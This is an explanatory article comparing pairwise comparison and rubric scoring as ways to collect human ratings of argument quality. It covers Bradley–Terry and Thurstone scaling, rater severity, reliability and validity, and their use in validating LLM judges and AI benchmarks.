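# Pairwise Comparison and Rubric Scoring of Argument Quality: How to Design Human Ratings of Open-Ended Reasoning

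## How raters' judgements become scores for arguments

Human ratings of argument quality are judgements of how good a piece of reasoning is, recorded in a form that researchers can count. Teachers have long needed them to mark persuasive essays, and developers of AI systems now need them to measure how well a language model reasons about questions that have no answer key.

Raters mostly judge arguments in one of two formats. In a *pairwise comparison*, which educational researchers call comparative judgement, a rater sees two arguments and says which is better. In *rubric scoring*, a rater applies written criteria to one argument and gives it a number. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers use both formats on the same legal tasks. They note that people who build tests for AI rarely justify choosing one format over the other.

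### Why a human verdict has to serve as the reference

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when it has no accessible answer and no agreed procedure for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total effect on well-being, is the correct moral theory. Whether a proof is valid and whether a compound causes cancer are not conceptual questions, because a reader can check the proof line by line and a laboratory can test the compound.

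Economic arguments usually mix claims that can be proved or tested with value judgements that can't. A proof can show whether a list of demands on a voting rule contradicts itself, but not which demands the rule ought to meet. Similarly, a case for a higher minimum wage combines a claim about jobs, which data could in principle test, with a judgement about whose losses matter more.

Yang and colleagues reject the outcome of a lawsuit as a measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law plainly favours its side.

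Open-ended arguments have no answer key, so the verdicts of competent people have to serve instead. These verdicts are called *reference judgements*. Anyone who uses an *LLM judge*, a large language model that compares or scores arguments, needs a *validation set* of human-rated items to check it against.

This method depends on raters being able to judge an argument by more than whether they like its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues bet that they can, and give two objections to utilitarianism as an example. The trolley objection appeals to cases in which our moral intuitions seem to track more than consequences. The infinity objection is that the theory has difficulty handling infinite utilities. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection challenges something more central to the theory, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can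 also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if the theory is restricted to finite cases.

In a rating test that Cooper and colleagues ran, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was after discussing it. But when a critique relied on appeals to intuition, the raters' own intuitions influenced their scores, and intuitions tend to correlate with views about the conclusion.

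*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) treats argument quality as a prime example of a subjective task, on which people with different experiences and values are bound to disagree. If that is right, a reference judgement always belongs to a particular panel, and whoever publishes the ratings ought to describe that panel.

### What "argument quality" can mean

An argument is a claim with premises that support it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) includes a short argument that states should abolish the death penalty because it legitimizes an irreversible act of violence and because fallible courts will always run some risk of executing innocent people. One reader might ask whether those premises are enough to support the conclusion, another whether the argument would persuade a jury,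 and a third whether it addresses the objections a defender of the death penalty would raise.

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) turned these differences into a taxonomy that is still the most widely used. Its 15 dimensions are the three main ones in the table, their eleven sub-dimensions, and overall quality.

| Aspect | Main dimension | What the rater judges | Sub-dimensions |
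|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency | Whether believable, relevant premises give enough support to the conclusion | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness | Whether the text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness | Whether the text helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency (rebuttal of foreseeable counterarguments) |

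An argument's quality is different from the truth of its conclusion. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) give two examples in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*. "All cats are mammals, therefore all cats are mammals" is valid and has a true premise and conclusion, but it is worthless as an argument because it could convince only someone who already agreed. Inferring from an "organic" sticker that an orange carries less pesticide is a decent argument, even though the conclusion might be false because the orange was mislabelled.

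A good argument is also different from a persuasive text. An invalid argument for an untenable conclusion can score well on rhetoric if the crowd likes it. The everyday word "strong" can refer to either quality, and Wachsmuth and colleagues quote the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's question whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Raters who aren't told which meaning to use will decide for themselves, and probably not all in the same way. Cooper and colleagues specify in their rubric that an appeal to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject dualism, adds nothing to a critique's strength, however well it might persuade a reader.

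Raters find it hard to separate the aspects in practice. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 304 short debate-forum arguments on all 15 dimensions, and the scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Ivanova and Gubelmann re-examined those scores and found that one expert had given the local and global versions of the same sub-dimension identical marks more than 80 per cent of the time. They suspect that raters who see an argument in isolation imagine their own audience for it, so they recommend judging dialectical quality only where the rater knows the audience or the opposing side. For philosophical material, this is a good reason to have raters judge critiques of a stated position, since the position provides much of the missing context.

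### One argument and two critiques, in both formats

Cooper and colleagues' dataset contains a playful attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both look like plain statements of fact, but it follows from them that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the *belief critique*, the argument fails because the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". According to another, the *truth critique*, the "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, since anyone who asserts that endorses whatever moral beliefs she has.

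In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads both critiques and picks one. The truth critique should win easily because it is right about the argument's flaw. The belief critique is mistaken, since a report that somebody holds a moral belief is purely descriptive. The comparison records only that the rater preferred the truth critique.

With a rubric, the rater scores each critique separately. Cooper and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. *Correctness* is the share of the critique that is true, and *clarity* is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning. Two further criteria cover irrelevant padding and whether the critique keeps to one issue. Three raters gave these scores:

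| Criterion | Belief critique | Truth critique |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The table preserves information that the comparison loses. The belief critique is clear and aims at the right target; it simply fails to hit it. And the truth critique is close to perfect by a written standard, where a comparison would show only that it beat a poor rival. (Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the belief critique 0.9 overall. This is the kind of error that a validation set exists to catch.)

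Converting these scores into a pairwise verdict loses information, because the scores can't be recovered from the verdict. But rubric scores aren't necessarily better data. A rater who gives one critique 0.45 and another 0.43 has implicitly ranked the first higher, but Cooper and colleagues expect very small differences to be mostly noise, and they give such pairs little weight when they test LLM judges.

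The two objections to utilitarianism are harder to judge, because one is more central and the other more solid. In a pairwise comparison, the rater has to weigh centrality against solidity, and the result doesn't show how they did it. A rubric makes the weighting visible, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Comparative or absolute, holistic or analytic

"Pairwise against rubric" runs together two choices that are independent of each other. One is whether the rater judges items against each other (*comparative*) or one at a time (*absolute*). The other is whether the rater gives one overall verdict (*holistic*) or separate verdicts on several criteria (*analytic*). All four combinations exist:

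| | Holistic | Analytic |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Which text is better? | Which text is better on logic? Which on rhetoric? |
| Absolute | A mark out of 10 on general impression | A score for each criterion in a rubric |

The least familiar design combines comparative and analytic rating. Ivanova and Gubelmann describe a dataset by Gienapp and colleagues in which crowd workers picked the better of two arguments on one dimension at a time.

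*Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts* (2022), a study of 130 essays by Flemish secondary-school students, used the other three combinations on the same texts. Two raters marked a subset of 31 essays both by general impression and with a rubric. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters score the same items, was 0.48 for general impression and 0.98 for the rubric. Both procedures are absolute, so the difference between comparing and scoring cannot explain the gap. Much of it probably came from the content of the rubric, which gave points for the presence of elements such as a claim or a counterargument. Two people can easily agree on whether an essay contains these elements without establishing whether it argues well.

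Judgements described as holistic can still be guided by criteria to some degree. In the Flemish study, the students who made the pairwise comparisons had a short list of things to keep in mind, including relevant arguments and a comprehensible text.

A match between formats also proves less when other design choices vary with the format. *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, a companion paper by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), used 736 pairs of arguments for which crowd workers had chosen the more convincing one. It compared those choices with experts' separate scores for the arguments. The rank correlation with overall quality was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match, so the two formats measure something in common. But the crowd workers were laypeople comparing holistically and the experts were scoring by criteria, so any of these differences could explain the remaining mismatch.

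### From comparisons to a scale

A pile of pairwise verdicts is not yet a set of scores. The usual tool for the conversion is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) traces to papers from 1929 and 1952. It assigns every item a positive value *w*, such that

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of *w*, written β. The formula then becomes a subtraction:

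ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = β_A − β_B

Suppose raters compare the trolley objection (A) with the infinity objection (B) ten times and prefer A in eight. The odds in A's favour are 8 to 2, or 4, so the gap between their scores is ln 4, about 1.39. Now suppose B beats a third objection, C, in six comparisons out of ten. The gap between B and C is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Adding the two gaps puts A 1.79 above C, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C about 86 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared them. Real verdicts are rarely this consistent, so software looks for the set of scores that makes all the observed verdicts together most probable.

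Only the differences between the values are meaningful. The predicted probabilities are the same whether C, B and A have the values 0, 0.41 and 1.79 or 100, 100.41 and 101.79. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out that multiplying every *w* by a constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale by a convention, such as making the *w* values sum to 1. Because the scale has no natural zero, three dreadful objections could get the same values as three brilliant ones. Values from two separate sets of arguments are therefore not comparable unless something links the sets, such as anchor items (items of agreed quality).

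A gap of 1.39 between two scores means that raters split four to one. The gap can be large even when one critique is only slightly better than another, if the difference is obvious enough that nearly everyone picks the better one. In the extreme case, an item that wins every comparison has no finite score, and the software needs an extra assumption to give it one.

Ten comparisons do not measure a gap precisely either. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error for eight wins and two losses is √(1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.79. The 95 per cent interval around 1.39 runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.9, so the two objections could be equally good.

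Finally, the model places all items on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B for its centrality, B to C for its rigour and C to A for its originality, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The standard version does not allow ties, though extensions do.

### From rubric scores to an average

Turning rubric scores into a result takes two steps, and the arithmetic is simpler than for pairwise comparisons. The first step is to combine each rater's scores across criteria. The rubric in the Flemish study gave 5 points for stating a claim and 10 for stating a counterargument, because its designers thought counterarguments took more critical thinking. The points added up to a total between 5 and 100. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used also subtract points, for example for invented facts.

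The method of combining ratings reflects a view about quality. Suppose a critique refutes a trivial aside, and a rater gives it 1.0 for strength and 0.1 for centrality. The average is 0.55, but the product is 0.1, which is surely more accurate. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to start the overall score from the product and then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. They also rely on the product because it is often unclear whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, and raters who divide the credit differently between strength and centrality can still arrive at the same product.

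The other step is to average across raters. The truth critique's overall scores were 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, so its mean is 0.98. The belief critique's mean is 0.02. On a coarse scale, researchers sometimes take the majority score instead. Wachsmuth and colleagues did this with their three-point scale, and used the middle score when the three experts all gave different scores.

### Terms for judging the ratings

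*Rater agreement* is how often raters give the same item the same verdict, or how close their verdicts are. In the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, the three experts gave identical scores for overall quality to 44 per cent of the arguments. Pairwise comparison and rubric scoring use different statistics for agreement, and the values do not mean the same thing.

*Reliability* is how closely the scores would match if other raters produced them. It describes the final scores, not individual ratings, so a large panel whose members often disagree can still produce a reliable average, though a small one may not. Wachsmuth and colleagues split ten crowd ratings per argument into two groups of five. On cogency, one group's averages agreed moderately with the experts' (0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the other group's hardly at all (0.05). For scores built from pairwise comparisons,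 the usual measure is *scale separation reliability*, which estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between items rather than error.

*Validity* is how closely the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. If raters always chose the longer text, they would agree perfectly and reproduce their scores every time, but those scores would measure length rather than argument quality.

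*Severity* is a rater's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other raters do. For example, one of three experts rating an argument for banning plastic water bottles gave it a point less than the others on several dimensions. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, note that such differences become visible when a group of judges makes absolute judgements. How much severity distorts the results depends on which raters score which arguments. Suppose one rater scores everything 0.2 lower than a colleague. If both rate the same two arguments, both averages fall by 0.1 and the order stays the same. If each rates a different argument, the 0.2 gap looks like a difference in quality even if there is none. In a pairwise comparison, one rater judges both items, so a constant severity cancels out. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch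 Approaches to Item Scaling*, shows formally that the paired design removes the judge's parameter experimentally, while a direct-response design has to remove it statistically.

*Calibration* is whether a given score means the same level of quality across raters, items and occasions. A judge who gives three critiques 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 where experts give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 has ranked them in the same order as the experts but is badly calibrated. The judge's scores can be used to choose the best of the three, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to publish.

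## The case for pairwise comparison

The case for pairwise comparison began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In the 1990s Alastair Pollitt, then director of research at a Cambridge exam board, brought Thurstone's method to exams in England. By 2004 he wanted exam boards to stop marking scripts altogether and compare them instead.

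### Telling two things apart

Thurstone started from the fact that the same specimen, such as a page of handwriting, looks slightly better on one day than on another. When two pages are close in quality, the impressions they make overlap, so a rater sometimes prefers the page that usually looks worse. Thurstone used this inconsistency to build a scale, placing two specimens closer together the more often people disagree about which is better.

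His law puts this in a formula:

S_A − S_B = x_AB × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S is an item's place on the scale, and σ is how much impressions of it fluctuate. r is the correlation between impressions of the two items, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. x_AB is the share of verdicts in A's favour, converted into a distance on the normal curve. If every item fluctuates equally and r is zero, the formula simplifies to S_A − S_B = 1.41 x_AB, measured in units of σ. For the trolley objection, which won eight out of ten comparisons in the earlier example, x_AB is 0.84 and the gap is about 1.19 units.

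Thurstone thought this short version was fit only for "rather coarse scaling". Bramley (2007) notes in *Paired Comparison Methods* that it is still the version examiners use, with a slightly different curve that turns it into the Bradley–Terry model.

Thurstone's law shows how to build a scale from comparisons, but not that people are bad at scoring. For that claim, Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, relied on the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote, "There is no absolute judgment. All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." On this view, an examiner who marks an essay against a description of grade B work is really comparing it with other essays, remembered or imagined. Different examiners have different essays in mind, so they apply different standards even when they use the same description. Pollitt also cited Laming's estimate that people can reliably distinguish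 only about five categories this way, and suspected that this was why A levels, the English school-leaving exams, had five pass grades.

The experiments behind such estimates mostly used simple sensations. In work George Miller reviewed in 1956, listeners could identify only about six pitches without error when they heard tones one at a time, but people can hear much smaller differences between two tones played in succession. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Assessing extended writing* (2017) gives a visual example: it is hard to rate a shade of blue from 1 to 10 for darkness, but easy to pick the darker of two blues.

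Comparing two long essays differs from comparing two shades of blue, however, because a rater can't take in both essays at once and has to judge the second against a memory of the first. Bramley suspects that raters might then fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, add that advocates tend to quote only part of Laming's point. He also wrote that comparisons are themselves "little better than ordinal", and he concluded that exams should keep to questions with objectively markable answers.

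Pollitt answered that the method works. He and his colleagues had tried it for over ten years on exams ranging from mathematics to spoken English, and nearly all the examiners judged consistently, though many had grave doubts at first. He later argued that Thurstone's psychological theory was unnecessary, since the method succeeded even where the theory's conditions did not hold. Kelly and colleagues object, rightly it seems, that advocates can't both justify a method by its psychology and dismiss the psychology as irrelevant. The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that comparing is easier, but only trials with long texts can show whether it is more accurate.

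### What cancels when one rater reads both

The next part of the case doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose rater J would give argument A the score

X_JA = S_A − F_J + e_JA

where S_A is the argument's quality, F_J is the rater's severity and e_JA is random noise. If the same rater also reads argument B, the difference between the two scores is

X_JA − X_JB = (S_A − S_B) + (e_JA − e_JB)

The rater's severity, F_J, cancels out of the difference. The rater prefers A whenever the difference is positive, so severity does not affect the verdict. Bramley sets out this derivation, which follows Andrich's.

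When different people score different arguments, differences in severity can reverse a ranking. If argument A has a quality of 0.70 and argument B has a quality of 0.60, then, ignoring noise, a strict rater with a severity of 0.25 would give A 0.45, and a lenient rater with a severity of −0.10 would give B 0.70. Either rater would choose A if they compared the two arguments directly.

Pairwise comparison can also separate items that get the same score on a coarse scale. Bramley and Oates (2011), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, describe a severe examiner who thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient one who thinks both deserve an A. The examiners disagree about the grade, and neither examiner's grades rank the two pieces, but they may still agree on which piece is better.

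Raters also differ in how they use the middle of a scale. English exam boards used to have examiners judge whether a script from another board was below, at or above their own board's standard. Some examiners judged a wide range of scripts to be at the standard, and others only a narrow range. Bramley points out that with a wide enough middle category, no difference between the boards would ever appear. Making examiners choose the better of two scripts removed the problem, but allowing ties would bring it back.

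Thurstone had noticed a related effect within a single rater. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, so the effect of the mood mostly cancels out too. Thurstone also noticed an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, but he expected it to be slight for complex material such as handwriting.

The noise terms do not cancel. If they are independent and equally large, the variance of the difference is twice that of a single score. Pairwise comparison also does not remove a rater's dislike of a particular kind of argument. Suppose a rater distrusts all appeals to intuition and would take 0.2 off the trolley objection but nothing off the infinity objection. That penalty applies to only one side of the comparison, so it remains after the subtraction and can determine the verdict.

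When Thurstone extended his law from one person to a group, he assumed that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A panel of philosophers may well be split in this way over appeals to intuition.

So comparison removes only one specific error, and statistical adjustment can often remove the same error from rubric scores.

### Judging quality without listing it

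An exam board wants to know how good a student's work is overall, but it asks examiners for dozens of small judgments and treats their total as the overall judgment. Pollitt saw no reason why this total should be accurate, and this was his deepest objection to marking. He also thought that marking distorted exams, because question writers had to avoid good questions whose answers were hard to mark consistently.

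The case for pairwise comparison draws on an older idea about expertise. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, traces it to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A tea taster learns from examples to recognise a good tea, without being able to state the rules for doing so. The education researcher Dylan Wiliam applied the same idea to examiners. He argued that when examiners agree, it is because they already share a notion of the standard, not because they interpret the written criteria the same way.

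The wording of real mark schemes gives this argument some support. AQA, an English exam board, puts "compelling" writing in its top band and "highly engaging" writing in the band below. An examiner who can tell the two apart has probably learned to do so from reading essays rather than from the mark scheme.

The point is even stronger for open-ended arguments. The best critique of a philosophical position may raise a consideration that nobody had thought of, so a rubric written in advance could not include a specific criterion for it. A general criterion such as "strength" can cover it, but the rater must then rely on unstated judgement again.

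Kimbell's e-scape project tested holistic comparison on 357 design portfolios from English and Welsh schools, each the record of about seven hours' work. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers, made about 3,400 comparisons, fewer than 6 per cent of the possible pairs. The scale separation reliability was 0.95. Several teachers said that comparing portfolios let them reward excellent work that did not fit an exam board's criteria. In a later study, Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, with a reliability of 0.97.

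These figures probably overstate reliability. The software in both studies was adaptive, meaning that it used the verdicts so far to choose closely matched pairs. A comparison is most informative when the two scripts are equal. Pollitt calculated that it gives only 64 per cent as much information when one script has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and 36 per cent as much when the chance is 90 per cent. But Bramley later showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure, and the developers accepted this and changed the software.

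Kimbell reports an International Baccalaureate case in which two teams compared the same essays on the theory of knowledge, which are much closer to philosophy than design portfolios are. The reliability was 0.95, but the two teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64.

Even high agreement among judges would not establish validity, because judges can agree when they share a bias, such as a preference for longer texts. Pollitt asked in 2009 what better evidence of validity there could be than many judges agreeing that the same piece is better. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and think it incomplete.

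Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied with findings from a decade of their own research. This is a better defence because it treats validity as something to test in each case. *Five go marking an exam question* reports a test that went badly, in which university staff compared exam scripts consistently but their results agreed poorly with conventional marks. The worst discrepancies seemed to come from inadequate criteria for judging. Experts may still need to be told what to judge, even if they cannot list every quality they value.

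### Argument researchers take up the method

Researchers who study arguments computationally turned to pairwise comparison because their raters agreed too little on rubric scores. In the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, agreement among the three experts ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across dimensions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts were also expensive, and crowd workers were likely to do worse.

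In 2016, Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych used pairwise comparison to rate 1,052 arguments on 32 issues. They paired each argument with every other argument on the same issue, and five crowd workers judged which was more convincing in each of the more than 16,000 pairs. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best-ranked worker on each pair matched the final label 93.5 per cent of the time. That figure overstates how well the workers agreed, since it leaves out the other four.

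Habernal and Gurevych turned the verdicts into scores using PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Each comparison counts as a link from the losing argument to the winning one, so an argument scores well by beating other high-scoring arguments.

Potash and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, collected pairwise comparisons of passages from Bing and trained models to rank them. An argument's win rate was a better training target than its PageRank score, and training directly on the pairs worked better than either. Both scores were computed from the comparisons, so the study tested different uses of pairwise data. It does not show that comparison is better than scoring, although it is sometimes read that way.

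Comparing every pair quickly becomes too expensive as the number of arguments grows. Thirty-two arguments make 496 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. Gienapp and colleagues set out to find how few comparisons would be enough.

Their sampling method divides the arguments into equal groups and arranges the groups in a ring. Raters compare each argument with every other argument in its own group and in the two neighbouring groups. With 32 arguments in eight groups of four, that makes 48 comparisons within groups and 128 between them, or 176 of the 496 possible pairs. Every argument appears in 11 comparisons, and the ring links all the arguments, directly or through others. For n arguments in k groups, the number of comparisons is 3n²/(2k) − n/2.

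A Bradley–Terry model then estimates the results of the missing pairs. It assumes *stochastic transitivity*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Gienapp and colleagues added a threshold for ties, so that the model gives some probability to "no preference" when two arguments are close enough. They also added an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against every real argument, which keeps the score of an unbeaten argument finite.

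They tested the design on 20 issues from Habernal and Gurevych's data, with 32 arguments each. They used the scores from all 2,480 judgements per issue (496 pairs, five workers each) as the benchmark.

| Judgements per issue | Share of the full set | Correlation with the full set's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 496 (every pair once) | 20% | 0.95 |
| 368 | 14% | 0.92 |
| 176 | 7% | 0.82 |
| 80 | 3% | 0.66 |
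| 32 | 1% | 0.47 |

Spreading judgments over more pairs worked better than repeating them on the same pairs. For roughly the same effort as in the second row, having two workers judge each of fewer pairs gave a correlation of 0.91, and having four workers judge each of even fewer pairs gave 0.86. However, the test shows only how well a small sample of crowd verdicts reproduces a larger set of crowd verdicts, and both could be wrong about quality.

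Gienapp and colleagues then built a new collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from online debate portals. Crowd workers answered three questions about each sampled pair: which text had the better logical structure, which had the better style, and which would be more useful in a debate. Each question about each pair was answered by one worker, for a total of 41,859 judgements.

They advertise a saving of up to 93 per cent over having five workers compare every pair, as Habernal and Gurevych had done. Most of that comes from using one worker instead of five, which alone saves 80 per cent. The ring design then cuts the remaining work to about a third. The method saves no money compared with rubric scoring. By their estimate, having five workers score each argument from 0 to 4 would have cost about $150 per dimension, while the comparisons cost $268.54.

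They considered the extra money well spent because earlier studies had found graded scores unreliable and because comparisons give finer distinctions. But they did not collect graded scores for the same arguments, so their study doesn't show which format would have done better. For a fair test, the same raters need to judge the same texts in both formats, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with lawyers.

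### Circular preferences

The assumption of a single scale fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pollitt admits he was not sure the verdicts would be transitive when he first applied the method to exams. One of his early studies gave him some reason for doubt, because untrained judges attended to only a few features of each performance, and those features differed with the level of quality.

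Some cycles would appear even if the assumption were true. Raters who choose at random produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Noisy but sensible raters produce fewer. In the earlier example, A beats B with a probability of 0.8, B beats C with 0.6, and A beats C with 0.86. If each pair gets one verdict, a cycle still occurs about 14 per cent of the time. A raw count of cycles therefore means little without an estimate of how many noise would produce. The Bradley–Terry model also implies that noise produces cycles in both directions equally often, so a clear surplus in one direction would be evidence of a real circular preference.

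Few studies report how often comparisons of arguments form cycles. Gienapp and colleagues don't report it for their own data, and they knew of no evidence that convincingness forms a strict order. Habernal and Gurevych assumed that it does and built a cycle-free graph before computing their scores. Potash and colleagues found that filtering for transitivity cleaned up crowd data better than filtering by confidence in each verdict, which suggests that many cycles in crowd data result from carelessness.

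With experts, the same filter could discard real disagreement. Suppose one philosopher ranks three critiques A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The cycle reflects a disagreement about what matters, which a single quality scale would hide. Asking about one aspect of quality at a time, as Gienapp and colleagues did, should make such cycles rarer.

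Researchers can at least see where the model fails. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but valued the checks of internal consistency that came with it. Pollitt's software flagged surprising judgements, such as a judge preferring a script that had only an 8.6 per cent chance of winning. A few such surprises are normal, but a cluster around one script or one judge gives the researcher a reason to reread the texts.

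### When side-by-side and separate verdicts conflict

People sometimes rank two things one way when they see them together and the other way when they see them separately. In a 1990s experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the dictionary in good condition offered more. Hsee's explanation was that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

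Some flaws in an argument are hard to notice without a comparison. A reader can easily judge the prose of a case for a higher minimum wage, but is less likely to notice that it never mentions how employers might respond, unless a rival argument next to it does. In such cases, the side-by-side judgment is better informed and so deserves more trust.

Comparison can also draw raters' attention to differences that hardly matter. If two critiques make the same decisive point and one adds a second example, a rater may choose that one because nothing else distinguishes them. Scored separately, the two would rightly get about the same mark.

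Bramley notes in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* that holistic judgements of which exam script is better often differ from the order of the marks. Pollitt blamed the marks, pointing to the meetings at which examiners set grade boundaries. They regularly found scripts that had the marks for an A but did not seem worth one, and others just below the boundary that did. But these mismatches can't be attributed to Hsee's effect alone, because the scripts were marked analytically as well as separately.

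Which verdict to trust also depends on the decision being made. A side-by-side verdict suits a choice between two drafts, but not a decision about whether either is good enough to publish. When the two formats disagree about a pair, researchers can ask the raters what decided the comparison. Raters who cite an unanswered objection have probably noticed something the separate scores missed, but if they cite an extra example, the comparison probably gave it too much weight.

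## The case for scoring against a rubric

When a rater picks the better of two arguments, the choice doesn't show why they preferred it. Researchers can ask afterwards, but by then the rater may have decided on grounds that nobody else would accept. A rubric specifies the acceptable grounds in advance. It also lets a rater judge a single argument, or conclude that two arguments are both bad.

### Showing why an argument scored as it did

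Universities moved steadily towards fixed marking criteria from the mid-1990s. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, opposes the practice but lists the usual reasons for it. Students who know the criteria can aim at them and see afterwards how their grades were decided. It also seems fairer to judge all students by the same template, and against a fixed standard rather than against each other.

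Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, around rubrics because they found public votes between chatbot answers noisy, subjective and hard to interpret.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use a typical scoring formula to grade long research reports by AI systems. Each criterion *i* has a weight w_i between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The grader sets m_i to 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

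S = Σ w_i m_i / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric for an essay on the minimum wage has three positive criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a 4-point penalty for confusing hourly wages with total earnings. An essay that meets the first criterion, earns half credit on the second, misses the third and makes the error scores (5 + 1.5 − 4)/10 = 0.25. Anyone who thinks this is too harsh can see that the error lowered the score by 0.4 and can check whether the essay contains that error.

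Other people can check the rubric too. Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts whether each criterion was valid, and the experts agreed for 93.9 per cent of the criteria. This is good evidence that few criteria were bad, but weaker evidence that none were missing.

Separate scores also help identify a report's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues distinguish mandatory criteria from optional ones, because a report that scores 60 per cent overall could lack something essential or only polish.

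Raters may apply the same written criteria differently. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found acceptable reliability when trained raters used rubrics, but it also cites studies in which raters still interpreted the same criteria differently.

### Judging an argument on its own

An argument can lose a comparison because it is terrible or because its rival is superb.

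In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on realistic job tasks, professionals compare an AI system's work with a human expert's. The win rate counts every loss the same, however bad the work was. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3 per cent were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which meant that a client could have used the work. In another 23 per cent, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human expert's.

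A low score carries this extra information only if raters share a standard for what it means, which usually takes training or example texts.

Raters can also score an argument when there is no other on the same question to compare it with. They can judge how well an objection to utilitarianism and a case for a higher minimum wage each support their conclusions, even though knowing which is better would be of little use. And they can score a new argument without rereading the old ones.

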